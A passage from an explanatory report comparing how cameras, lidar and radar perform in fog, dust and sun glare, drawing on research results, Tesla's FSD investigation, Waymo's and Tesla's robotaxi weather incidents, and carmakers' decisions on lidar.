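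Measurements are close to this estimate. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) found that the lidars tested reached only about 25 metres once visibility fell below 50 metres. Lidar therefore wouldn't make highway speeds safe in thick fog. Under the earlier assumptions, a car that brakes by itself can stop within 41 metres from about 46 mph.

Droplets also reflect some laser light straight back, and the lidar can register this reflection as an object. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* compared three models, which differed widely. One began to register false objects when visibility fell below 2,500 metres and another when it fell below 800 metres, while the third almost never did.

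Better processing may recover some of the lost range. Most lidars keep only the strongest peaks in the returning light. *Fog-FWL* (2026) shows that this discards most of the reflections from objects in dense fog, and provides recordings of the whole signal so that researchers can try to recover those reflections. It does not yet report how many objects can be detected this way.

*Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) used the false reflections to estimate, about 14 times a second, how far a lidar could detect objects. In two recordings from real cars in very heavy fog, the estimate was 17 to 19 metres. In a separate set of test scenarios, the method predicted the distance at which the lidar would first detect an object, and its average error was 2 metres. A car with lidar could therefore measure how poor its visibility is, while FSD has to judge this from its camera images.

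Fog weakens radar far less than lidar. Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, roughly a hundred times the width of the largest fog droplets, so they mostly pass by. The International Telecommunication Union's *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023) lists a water content of 0.5 grams per cubic metre for thick fog, with visibility of about 50 metres. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, and 10°C, the ITU's standard formula gives a loss of about 1.6 decibels per kilometre. At that rate, a radar echo from a car 50 metres away loses less than 4 percent of its power to the fog, while a lidar pulse loses 99.96 percent. At 133 metres, the radar echo loses about 9 percent.

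### Dust and smoke

Dust weakens light by the same exponential law. Most airborne grains are also much smaller than a radar wavelength, so dust should weaken radar signals only slightly, though the ITU formula covers only water.

Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, tested lidar in dust on a construction site, where they are developing a self-driving dump truck. A single laser pulse can return one echo from the dust and another from something behind it. When the lidar kept only the strongest echo, it recorded mostly the dust cloud. It recorded more of the ground and objects beyond the cloud when it kept the last echo instead.

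Otsuki and colleagues also removed very weak echoes, which came mostly from dust, unless they came from the ground. Traffic cones and a mannequin behind the dust still gave strong echoes, but the filter could also remove a real object that reflects poorly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dark materials that return too little laser light as a known cause of lidar failure, so a person in dark clothes behind dust would be a harder test than a traffic cone.

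Fog and smoke degrade lidar more than cameras or radar, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a survey of imaging radar research. In dense smoke, vehicles that used lidar alone to track their own movement drifted badly off course, and adding radar improved the tracking.

### Sun glare

A low sun saturates the pixels around it. It also weakens contrast elsewhere in the image, because sunlight scatters inside the lens and off dirt and scratches on the windscreen.

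In the earlier example of a car in front of a low sun, the sensor read 32 for the car and 40 for the road, so the road was 25 percent brighter. If stray light adds 160 to both, the readings become 192 and 200, and the road is only 4 percent brighter. Software can subtract an even haze, but it can't subtract the random noise that comes with the extra light, and direct photon counting doesn't remove that noise either. The uncertainty in the difference between two pixels rises from 13 electrons to 31, while the difference stays at 20 electrons.

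Lidar avoids most sun glare because it supplies its own light and has a filter that blocks nearly all other wavelengths. Some sunlight still gets through, so lidar can miss a weak reflection when its beam points almost directly at the sun. At Rimrock, the sun was about two degrees above the horizon. On a level road, the beams from a roof-mounted lidar that hit the 4Runner would have pointed level or slightly down, so the sun would probably have affected few of them. The sun emits too little energy at radar frequencies to interfere noticeably with radar.

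This conclusion rests more on physics than on road tests, because there is little research data on glare. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, sorts driving datasets by the conditions they cover. One of them, MSU-4S, has camera, lidar and radar data for night, rain and snow, but not for fog or glare. Another survey, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), describes a glare dataset, but that dataset is mainly about recognising traffic signs. It can't show how far away each sensor detects a stopped car in front of a low sun.

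### The limits of radar

Radar's long waves pass through fog, but they make it hard to measure direction. A radar's angular resolution, in radians, is roughly its wavelength divided by the effective width of its antenna. A radar using 4-millimetre waves needs an antenna about 22 centimetres wide for one-degree resolution. One degree covers 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres. At that distance, a cheaper radar with four-degree resolution would blur together everything across 7 metres, or nearly two lanes.

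The 4D imaging radar used in *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) measures distance, direction, height and speed. It has a resolution of one degree both horizontally and vertically. Even at this resolution, it might not separate a person from a car beside them 100 metres away.

Radar also has difficulty with stationary objects, for a related reason. It easily picks out a moving car by its speed. But when a Tesla is travelling at 29 metres per second, a stopped car straight ahead, the road signs and the bridges all approach at that same speed, so radar can distinguish them only by position.

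Measuring height helps a radar distinguish a bridge from a car on the road. The underside of a bridge 5 metres above the road is about three degrees up at 100 metres, which is enough for an imaging radar to tell the two apart. At 250 metres, it is only about one degree up, so the two may merge. Paek and colleagues compared a network that used height with one that didn't, and the detection score was 47.4 with height and 40.1 without it.

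That score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a network finds more of the real objects and falls when it reports false ones.

Radar also produces ghosts, which are false detections of objects. A radar signal can bounce off a guardrail on its way to or from a car, so the echo arrives late and from the wrong direction. If the signal bounces off the rail both ways, the radar places a mirror image of the car behind the rail. When the real car is 3 metres from the rail, the ghost appears 6 metres to the car's side. Imaging radar still receives the false echo, but it can locate the ghost more precisely, which may help software recognise that the ghost is off the road.

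These weaknesses lower radar's scores. Paek and colleagues cite results from nuScenes, a widely used dataset recorded with older radars, on which the best lidar network scored 69.7 and the best radar network 4.9. In later tests with an imaging radar, radar alone scored 47 and lidar 73. The datasets and scoring differ, so the results are only roughly comparable, but imaging radar seems to close much of the gap with lidar.

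### A road test in northern Europe

Bijelic and colleagues, several of whom worked at Mercedes-Benz, ran the best-known test of cameras, lidar and radar in fog. They drove 10,000 kilometres in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in 2019 and labelled about 1,000 images from dense fog, which they defined as visibility below 100 metres. They also recorded cars and people in a fog chamber at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres.

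They trained their networks only on clear-weather data, then scored how well the networks detected cars on the road in all kinds of weather. The table gives average precision for objects that were moderately hard to detect.

| Sensors | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
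| All, simple fusion | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All, adaptive fusion | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

Much of this evidence supports Tesla's camera-only approach. The camera did as well in dense fog as in clear air, lidar's score fell by more than half, and simple fusion of all the sensors did worse than the camera alone. Fusion beat the camera in dense fog only when the network gave less weight to sensors whose data contained little detail.

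However, the foggy scenes were probably easier. Bijelic and colleagues note that scores can rise in bad weather because there is less traffic and fewer cars are hidden behind others. The scoring also suited the camera, because the networks had to draw a box around each car in the image, not work out its distance. The radar had no height data and reported at most 100 points. The fusion networks also used a fourth sensor, a near-infrared camera with its own flash, so the gain can't be credited to lidar and radar alone.

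### K-Radar and the choice of network

Paek and colleagues recorded the K-Radar dataset in South Korea, with 35,000 frames in seven kinds of weather. They found that radar beat lidar in fog, sleet and snow. But *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025), which used the same dataset to test a new way of combining sensors, reports much higher lidar scores with a different network. Both sets of scores below are for locating cars in three dimensions.

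| Study and sensors | Normal | Fog | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, radar | 49.9 | 52.8 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| 2022, lidar | 52.3 | 42.2 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| 2025, radar | 37.6 | 41.2 | 49.1 | 43.1 |
| 2025, lidar | 73.1 | 84.8 | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| 2025, lidar and radar | 86.6 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| 2025, camera, lidar and radar | 87.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 77.4 |

The 2025 study scored a narrow strip around the car's path, so its scores are not fully comparable with those from 2022. But lidar's fog score doubled on the same recordings, which suggests that the 2022 result depended as much on the network as on the sensor. The evidence for combining lidar and radar is stronger, since the combination beat either sensor alone in every kind of weather.

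Lidar probably scored high in K-Radar's fog, which should impair it, because the fog was thin. Paek and colleagues defined fog as weather in which distant objects look dim, and didn't measure visibility. The fog recordings total about six minutes, all in daytime. The snow and sleet scores are partly due to snow and frost building up on the front of the lidar, which had no wiper.

In another test in the 2025 study, a camera-only network scored 14.9 in normal weather and 49.1 with radar added. The gain is large, but the camera network is weak, according to the study itself. Because it scored so low even in normal weather, it can't stand in for Tesla's camera system.

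### Training cameras on fog

Tests in real fog are hard to compare because datasets rarely record how thick the fog was. Some researchers therefore add artificial fog to clear recordings. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), for example, simulates visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres.

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulated the whole drive, running a virtual Tesla Model 3 through 666 scenes, each in clear air and in three densities of fog, so that only the fog changed. The study defined visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent, not the 2 percent used in the formula above, so its fog is somewhat thinner at the same stated visibility. The camera results, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, were as follows.

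| Camera network | Clear | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 69.2 | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| Same, with a standard fog-removal filter | | 62.7 | 55.7 | 43.8 |
| Trained on foggy images | | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

The values in the first row fall steeply, unlike the camera's score in Bijelic and colleagues' test. This suggests that easier scenes had hidden some of the effect of real fog.

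The last row is good news for Tesla because it suggests that a camera can recover most of its lost performance if engineers train its software on enough images of fog. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in 0.01 percent of typical driving in North America. Tesla's fleet has driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD, so it may have covered about a million miles in thick fog, if drivers used FSD there as often as elsewhere. Tesla would still need to find recordings of those miles and know what was on the road.

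Training on foggy images worked better than removing the fog from them. Vehicle detection was no better with the network that produced the most realistic clear images than with a simple filter from 2009. Panwar and colleagues explain that such software can restore the appearance of what remains in the image, but not details the fog has erased.

In a simulation of the densest fog, lidar returned almost nothing beyond 36 metres. Adding radar to the camera and lidar raised the score by about one point at every fog density. But the simulated radar covered 43 percent of the vehicles being scored and didn't record how strongly each one reflected, so a real radar might add more. The results still need to be checked in real fog.

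### When the software doesn't know that the camera is blind

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested what happens when software keeps using a blinded camera. In recordings where snow, rain or fog covered the whole camera image, adding the camera to a network that combined lidar and radar lowered its score for locating cars on an overhead map from 59.0 to 55.6. With a second network, the score fell from 38.8 to 25.4. An extra sensor can therefore make a system worse, as Musk argues, though in these tests that sensor was the camera.

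Park and colleagues then trained the software to estimate how reliable each part of the camera image was and ignore the bad parts. This removed nearly all of the loss, with scores of 59.0 and 38.4.

During training, the software learned to estimate reliability by comparing the camera's data with the lidar's and radar's. On the road, it makes that estimate from the camera image alone. Tesla could try something similar by fitting lidar and radar to a few test cars, then using their recordings to train the software in camera-only cars to detect when the cameras can't see. This would address the defect NHTSA alleges without adding a sensor to customers' cars, but those cars still couldn't detect an obstacle hidden by fog.

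*Sparse4D-Radar* (2026) argues that cameras and imaging radars all around the car can replace expensive lidar, and reports that this combination remained stable in bad conditions. On the K-Radar dataset, cameras with radar scored well below lidar with radar, but the dataset's weak camera results make it a poor test of whether cameras and radar can replace lidar.

### How closely the experiments resemble a Tesla

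None of these studies tested FSD. Tesla has trained its network on far more video than any research dataset contains, and a wiper can clear the windscreen in front of the car's forward cameras. The studies therefore probably underestimate how well Tesla's cameras perform, except where pixels are saturated or the fog is very dense.

Average precision is also an indirect measure of safety. It treats a car missed at 20 metres much like one missed at 70, and doesn't measure whether the network detected the car early enough for the vehicle to brake. A network could miss a car in many distant frames and still detect it in time. The distance at which the system first detects an obstacle, which NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide, would be more useful.

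### Mark Rober's demonstration

In 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, compared a Tesla with a car that had lidar. Overclock3D's *YouTuber defeats Tesla Autopilot in cartoonish fashion* reports six tests. In some, a mannequin of a child stood in the road in clear air, artificial rain or artificial fog. In the last, Rober blocked the road with a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead.

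Futurism reported that the Tesla drove through the painted wall and also failed the rain and fog tests. The other car stopped in all three tests. It was a prototype based on a Lexus RX, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*, and it used technology from the lidar maker Luminar. Overclock3D calls it a Volvo EX90, apparently by mistake.

Rober used Autopilot, not FSD, so the video provides little evidence about the software that NHTSA is now investigating. The painted wall also didn't test poor visibility, because the camera had a clear view and the software misinterpreted the image. Drivers are unlikely ever to meet such a wall, but the test does show an advantage of measuring distance directly.

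The fog test is more relevant, and distance may explain why lidar succeeded in it despite its poor results in thick fog. A short, dense cloud 20 metres from the car could let through 2 percent of the lidar's light, the same share as natural fog with 100-metre visibility does at 50 metres. In the earlier example, the lidar has 100 times the signal it needs at 20 metres in clear air, but only 16 times at 50 metres. With 2 percent of the light left, it would detect an object at 20 metres but miss one at 50. A staged cloud can therefore make lidar look better than it would in a real fog bank.

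Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test later that month. A 2022 Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer still failed, the journalist Tangermann reported. But a Cybertruck with Hardware 4, using FSD, stopped every time, according to Carscoops. The result shows that a car with only cameras can detect a painted wall, but the vehicles differed in more than one way, so it's unclear whether the newer computer, the software or the cameras made the difference. Paul didn't repeat the tests with a mannequin or in rain, which Carscoops considered more realistic.

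## Driverless taxis in bad weather: Waymo and Tesla compared

Waymo and Tesla both run driverless taxis in US cities, and bad weather has interrupted both services. Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's Robotaxi service relies on cameras.

### Waymo's sensors

Waymo's newest system, the sixth generation, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, plus microphones for detecting sirens, according to Waymo (2024). Each camera records 17 megapixels, so the car needs fewer than half as many as the previous generation did.

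Waymo (2026) says its cameras identify traffic lights and signs, while short-range lidars cover the same areas so the software can attach accurate distances to the images. This matters when a cyclist passes or someone opens a car door. The company says its imaging radar tracks the distance, speed and size of objects, including in rain and snow. When weather limits a camera's view, lidar and radar are supposed to supply the missing information. Software also adjusts how each sensor works as conditions change, much like the adaptive fusion that did best in Bijelic and colleagues' fog tests.

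Waymo's sensors clean themselves and have heating elements. According to the company's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), this lets a car keep carrying passengers in bad weather without pulling over.

Waymo says its sensors' overlapping views extend up to 500 metres "in a range of weather conditions", but it gives no range for fog. Lidar can't reach nearly that far in dense fog, so Waymo's advantage there would come mainly from radar.

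### When Waymo slows down or suspends service

The software in each car makes some of the decisions. It distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road surface, and when it detects poor traction, it reduces speed and brakes and accelerates more gently. Each car also shares its measurements with the rest of the fleet in that city.

Waymo needs local measurements because official weather stations are often in the wrong places. According to Waymo (2022), one station south of San Francisco stands on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most Bay Area clouds, which are between 1,500 and 2,500 feet. The station can't detect fog in the streets below.

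Waymo also decides when to stop the whole service. In December 2025 it paused rides in San Francisco because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The company says it has clear guidelines for when its cars operate, but its 2025 post on weather gives no minimum visibility or maximum rainfall.

Waymo operated in 15 US cities in November 2026. It says its cars can handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and they regularly drive in fog in San Francisco. Its work in snow is newer. By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, including in upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and was expanding its operations in Detroit, Denver and Washington. The five areas in its published crash statistics get little or no snow, so those figures can't show how safely it drives in winter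 weather.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
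| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

The Waymo figures come from crashes the company reported under the Standing General Order, while the human figures come from police records and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would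 still be 74 percent lower. Waymo has published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles.

An independent study also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. Researchers at IIHS, the insurer-funded safety group, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than human drivers had, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, but the sample there was small.

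Neither comparison separates crashes by weather. Waymo also parks its cars in some of the worst conditions, while the human figures include people who drove through them. This makes Waymo look better, but probably not by much. If 1 percent of human miles were driven in storms when Waymo would suspend service, and people crashed three times as often per mile in those storms, leaving out those miles would lower the human crash rate by only about 2 percent.

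Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers do on city streets. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to lidar and radar, because the cars also keep to speed limits and never drive drunk or tired.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was apparently the car that, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, was swept into a creek in San Antonio.

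Waymo decided four days later to recall 3,791 driving systems. These included both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so the newer sensors had not solved the problem. The sensors had detected the water, but the software then responded incorrectly. Lidar and radar can help locate the surface of a flood, but neither easily measures its depth from a distance.

NHTSA's broader 2024 definition of the alleged defect in FSD would have covered this kind of failure, but its 2026 definition would not.

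As an interim fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flood risk was high. It was able to apply these restrictions on the day of the incident because it owns every affected car. According to the recall report, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

The interim fix failed a month later, on May 20, when another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had begun before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory, and that official alerts were only one of the inputs it used. Tesla would face the same difficulty if it relied on weather reports to restrict FSD.

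Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April. When Waymo resumed in Atlanta, Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the decision premature, according to AJC (2026). Witherite wanted regulators to require driverless car companies to show that their cars drive safely in bad weather before carrying passengers. NHTSA normally investigates problems after they appear, so such a rule would be a large change.

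The problem returned in San Francisco on November 18, when several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., according to the incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026).

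Five days later, Waymo acted sooner, shutting down its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before forecast storms and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Suspending service in advance is probably the safest response, but it leaves passengers without a ride when they may most need one.

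### Freeways and construction zones

In May 2026, Waymo suspended all its US freeway rides while it updated its software for construction zones and flooded roads, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026).

The update evidently didn't solve the construction problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and that it had temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

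NHTSA also opened an investigation in October 2025 into Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. There is no mention of poor visibility in the freeway reports or the school bus case. A car can accurately detect cones, police cars or a school bus and still respond to them incorrectly.

These failures support Tesla's argument that better AI matters more than extra sensors, at least for problems of this kind. Waymo's safety statistics cover only surface streets. The company has published no crash rate for freeways, where high speeds make poor visibility most dangerous.

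### Tesla's Robotaxi service

Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025 with about 10 Model Y cars, each with a safety monitor on board. Service ran from 6 a.m. to midnight and was limited in bad weather, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*.

Those limits could end a passenger's ride partway through. During a trip in 2025, Tesla called two Robotaxi passengers and asked them to get out because bad weather was coming, Futurism reported. The app gave "high service demand" as the reason. Moments later, the passengers hailed another Robotaxi back to where they had started. Ending the ride early may have been cautious, but it protected the passengers poorly because it left them outdoors as a storm approached.

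Tesla has published little else about its weather policy. Its *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service* let it change or cancel rides because of weather, but they cover rides in Level 2 cars, which a human supervises. In April 2026, Musk said Tesla would release unsupervised driving to its customers' cars gradually, and gave places with "a lot of weather challenges" as a reason for caution, according to the earnings-call transcript Alvarez published.

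Musk also said on the call that the Robotaxi expansion had not led to a single accident or injury. Tesla had reported crashes involving its Austin Robotaxis to NHTSA, starting in the summer of 2025, when the cars still carried monitors. Musk may have meant only the cars without monitors.

By September 2026, Tesla offered rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Texas had authorised it to operate 314 cars without a driver, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026). Some of those cars may have been for testing only.

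### The Cybercab and NHTSA's audit

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat car designed to drive itself, with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. EVwire summarizes Tesla's support page as saying that the car uses "camera vision and sensors", but doesn't specify the other sensors.

Tesla began commercial rides with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. US carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification. One question is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards don't apply to a car without conventional controls. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs, far more than Texas had authorised, so the figure probably includes cars that weren't yet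 in service.

NHTSA does not audit every new model. Zoox, a rival, faced a similar inquiry over its taxis without steering wheels and eventually received approval, according to *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026).

The audit is separate from the low-visibility case, and its opening document doesn't mention cameras, fog or glare, so the Cybercab could pass without anyone outside Tesla learning how far it can see in fog.

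In September, emergency crews in Austin trained to handle Tesla Cybercabs, shortly before expected severe weather (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*).

### When there is no driver to warn

A better visibility alert might satisfy NHTSA in cars with a driver, but a Cybercab passenger can't steer or brake in response to one. Tesla says riders can always ask a Robotaxi to pull over or stop, but the car still has to find a safe place and reach it.

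The car must therefore detect poor visibility by itself and, if necessary, reach a safe stopped state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Failing to detect it is more serious than in a supervised car, where an attentive driver might still notice the fog.

Lower speeds give a city taxi some safety margin. From 40 mph, a car that brakes hard half a second after detecting an obstacle stops in about 32 metres, compared with 75 metres from 65 mph. But if the software takes three seconds to recognise that glare has blinded its cameras, a car at 40 mph travels 54 metres before it begins to slow.

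Stopping in the lane can be dangerous too, since drivers behind may not see the car through the fog. To pull over, the car has to detect what is beside the road. A low sun usually blinds only the cameras that face it, so a Tesla could still use its side and rear cameras. Thick fog or dust impairs all the cameras. A Waymo would still have radar, and lidar at short range, to help it leave the road. This ability to pull over may be the strongest argument for extra sensors on a driverless car, even if they don't let it continue the trip.

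Pulling over can also go wrong. A passenger named Knudsen told AJC that during the Atlanta storm, her Waymo tried to pull over for safety at a church and got stuck in floodwater there.

Waymo's cars can request information about an unusual scene from a remote human agent, which helps in some situations. But an agent looking at a foggy camera image has the same problem as the software, and when glare hits at 40 mph there is no time to wait for an agent's answer.

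### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS found that other companies don't, so nobody can know how often their driverless cars crash.

Tesla has given only one mileage total. It said its Robotaxi service had driven a million unsupervised miles by the time the Cybercab launched, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Waymo had driven about 270 times as far by the end of June.

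Even a million miles without a crash shows little. The table uses Waymo's published crash rates for Austin to give the probability of driving a million miles without each type of crash. If crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per million miles, this probability is e^(−*r*).

| Type of crash | Human rate in Austin | Waymo's rate in Austin | Chance of none at the human rate | Chance of none at Waymo's rate |
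|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.25 | 0.52 | 4% | 59% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 2.32 | 0.24 | 10% | 79% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 0.00 | 84% | About 100% |

A first million miles without an injury crash would be fairly good evidence that Tesla's cars have such crashes less often than human drivers. It could not show whether they were as safe as Waymo's, and it would provide almost no evidence about serious crashes. Tesla also spread its miles over several cities, so the Austin rates are only a rough guide.

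The two services also drive under different conditions. Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars keep to roads the company has already mapped. Each company chooses its own areas, hours and weather limits. A monitor in a Tesla may prevent a crash that the software would have caused, so miles with a monitor can't be combined with miles without one. Tesla's redactions often hide whether weather contributed to a crash.

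## Carmakers that have added or dropped lidar

Carmakers have made different decisions about whether lidar is worth its price in privately owned cars, where a person still supervises the driving. Rivian is adding lidar, while Xpeng and Volvo have removed it. Unlike Tesla, Xpeng and Volvo kept radar.

### Rivian

Rivian, an American electric-car maker, announced in December 2025 that it would put lidar in the R2, a $45,000 crossover. The new sensor set has cameras totaling 65 megapixels, several radars and one forward-facing long-range lidar, according to a transcript of the event on the note-taking site Coconote. Edmunds also lists ultrasonic sensors. Fortune (2025) reported that Vidya Rajagopalan, Rivian's head of electrical hardware, said the company chose lidar because the sensors had become cheaper and performed better.

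Rivian's plans also explain the choice. It intends to move from hands-free to "eyes-off" driving some time after 2026, and later to Level 4 in privately owned cars. In an eyes-off car, the driver may look away from the road, so the car has to detect fog or glare early enough for the driver to take over. A second kind of sensor is more useful there than in a Level 2 car, where the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

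The first R2s have neither lidar nor Rivian's new computer, and *Rivian R2 2026* describes their automation as "L2+" rather than Level 3. InsideEVs reported that Rivian planned to start building R2s with lidar at the end of 2026. Because that date is so recent, there is no record yet of how the sensor affects crashes, and Rivian has not yet delivered the eyes-off driving it promised.

Rivian also expects the R2s to collect data for training its driving software. Engineers can use the lidar's distance readings to correct the camera software, much as Tesla once used radar to check its labels. Rivian has far fewer cars than Tesla, but those with lidar will provide measurements that Tesla's customer cars can't.

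### Chinese cars with and without lidar

Lidar has spread further in China. Xpeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, acknowledged in May 2026 that a rising share of models priced above 150,000 yuan (about $22,000, less than half the price of an R2) have it, according to EVMagz. This suggests lidar is no longer just for luxury cars, though it doesn't show how many of the cars with lidar are priced near the bottom of that range.

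In December 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its first permits for Level 3 cars. One approved model, the Arcfox Alpha S, comes with several lidars as standard. Another, the Changan Shenlan SL03, has cameras and no lidar, according to Gasgoo's *Is LiDAR No Longer Necessary in the Automotive Sector?* The rules do not require any particular sensor.

Industry analysts cited by Gasgoo regard lidar as a backup at Level 2 and a core sensor at Levels 3 and 4. But the SL03's permit shows that a car can meet China's Level 3 requirements without lidar. The permit doesn't show how well the car would detect a stopped truck in thick fog, and the permits don't set a standard for Level 2 systems like FSD.

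### Xpeng

In October 2024, Xpeng introduced the P7+ sedan, its first model with a new camera-based driving system that does not use lidar. Xpeng dropped lidar partly to cut costs. TechNode (2024) reported that Xpeng had told investors that "technological advancements" cut the cost of making the model by 25 percent. Removing lidar can explain only part of that saving.

Xpeng's reasoning resembles Tesla's. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, tried FSD on a visit to Silicon Valley and said it worked "extremely well", according to InsideEVs. The publication concluded that Xpeng had not designed its new driving system to use lidar. If so, adding lidar to the car would help little until Xpeng retrained the software.

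Xpeng has since moved further away from lidar. Chinese government filings for updated versions of its G6 and G9 SUVs made no reference to lidar, Motor1 found. In May 2026 it unveiled the GX, another SUV without lidar, and He Xiaopeng said the sensor was no longer essential for passenger cars. Xpeng also builds a Level 4 taxi on the GX platform and aims for a fully driverless service by 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou*. That service would be a much harder test of driving without lidar than a supervised car.

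### Volvo

Volvo promoted lidar as a safety feature of the EX90, its large electric SUV, and once claimed that the sensor could reduce serious crashes by up to 20 percent, according to CarExpert. It then decided to make lidar optional from 2026, but soon afterwards removed it altogether from the EX90 and the ES90 sedan, starting with the 2026 model year.

Volvo dropped lidar from its 2026 models. In a statement in Jalopnik's *Volvo Ends Relationship With Luminar, Drops Lidar For 2026 Models*, the company said it wanted to limit its supply-chain risk and blamed its supplier, Luminar, for failing to meet its contractual obligations. Electrek reported that Volvo terminated the contract on November 14, 2025, and that Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection a month later.

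The lidar also produced more data than the car's original computer could handle, and Volvo still struggled to integrate it after upgrading the computer, according to ArenaEV. Volvo has abandoned its planned lidar functions and will stop collecting lidar data from cars it has already delivered. It is paying Norwegian owners of cars with lidar 18,000 kroner (about $1,900) each, according to AutoTechInsight's *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop*. Some older Teslas similarly have a radar that the software ignores.

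Volvo now says its cars can be very safe "with or without a lidar". This doesn't strictly contradict its earlier claim, since a safe car could still be safer with lidar. But Volvo never delivered the functions meant to use the sensor, so the 20 percent remained a forecast. Volvo's experience is therefore weak evidence against lidar as a technology. However, the company had made lidar optional before the contract collapsed, which shows it thought a supervised car could do without the sensor.

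### Cars without lidar usually keep radar

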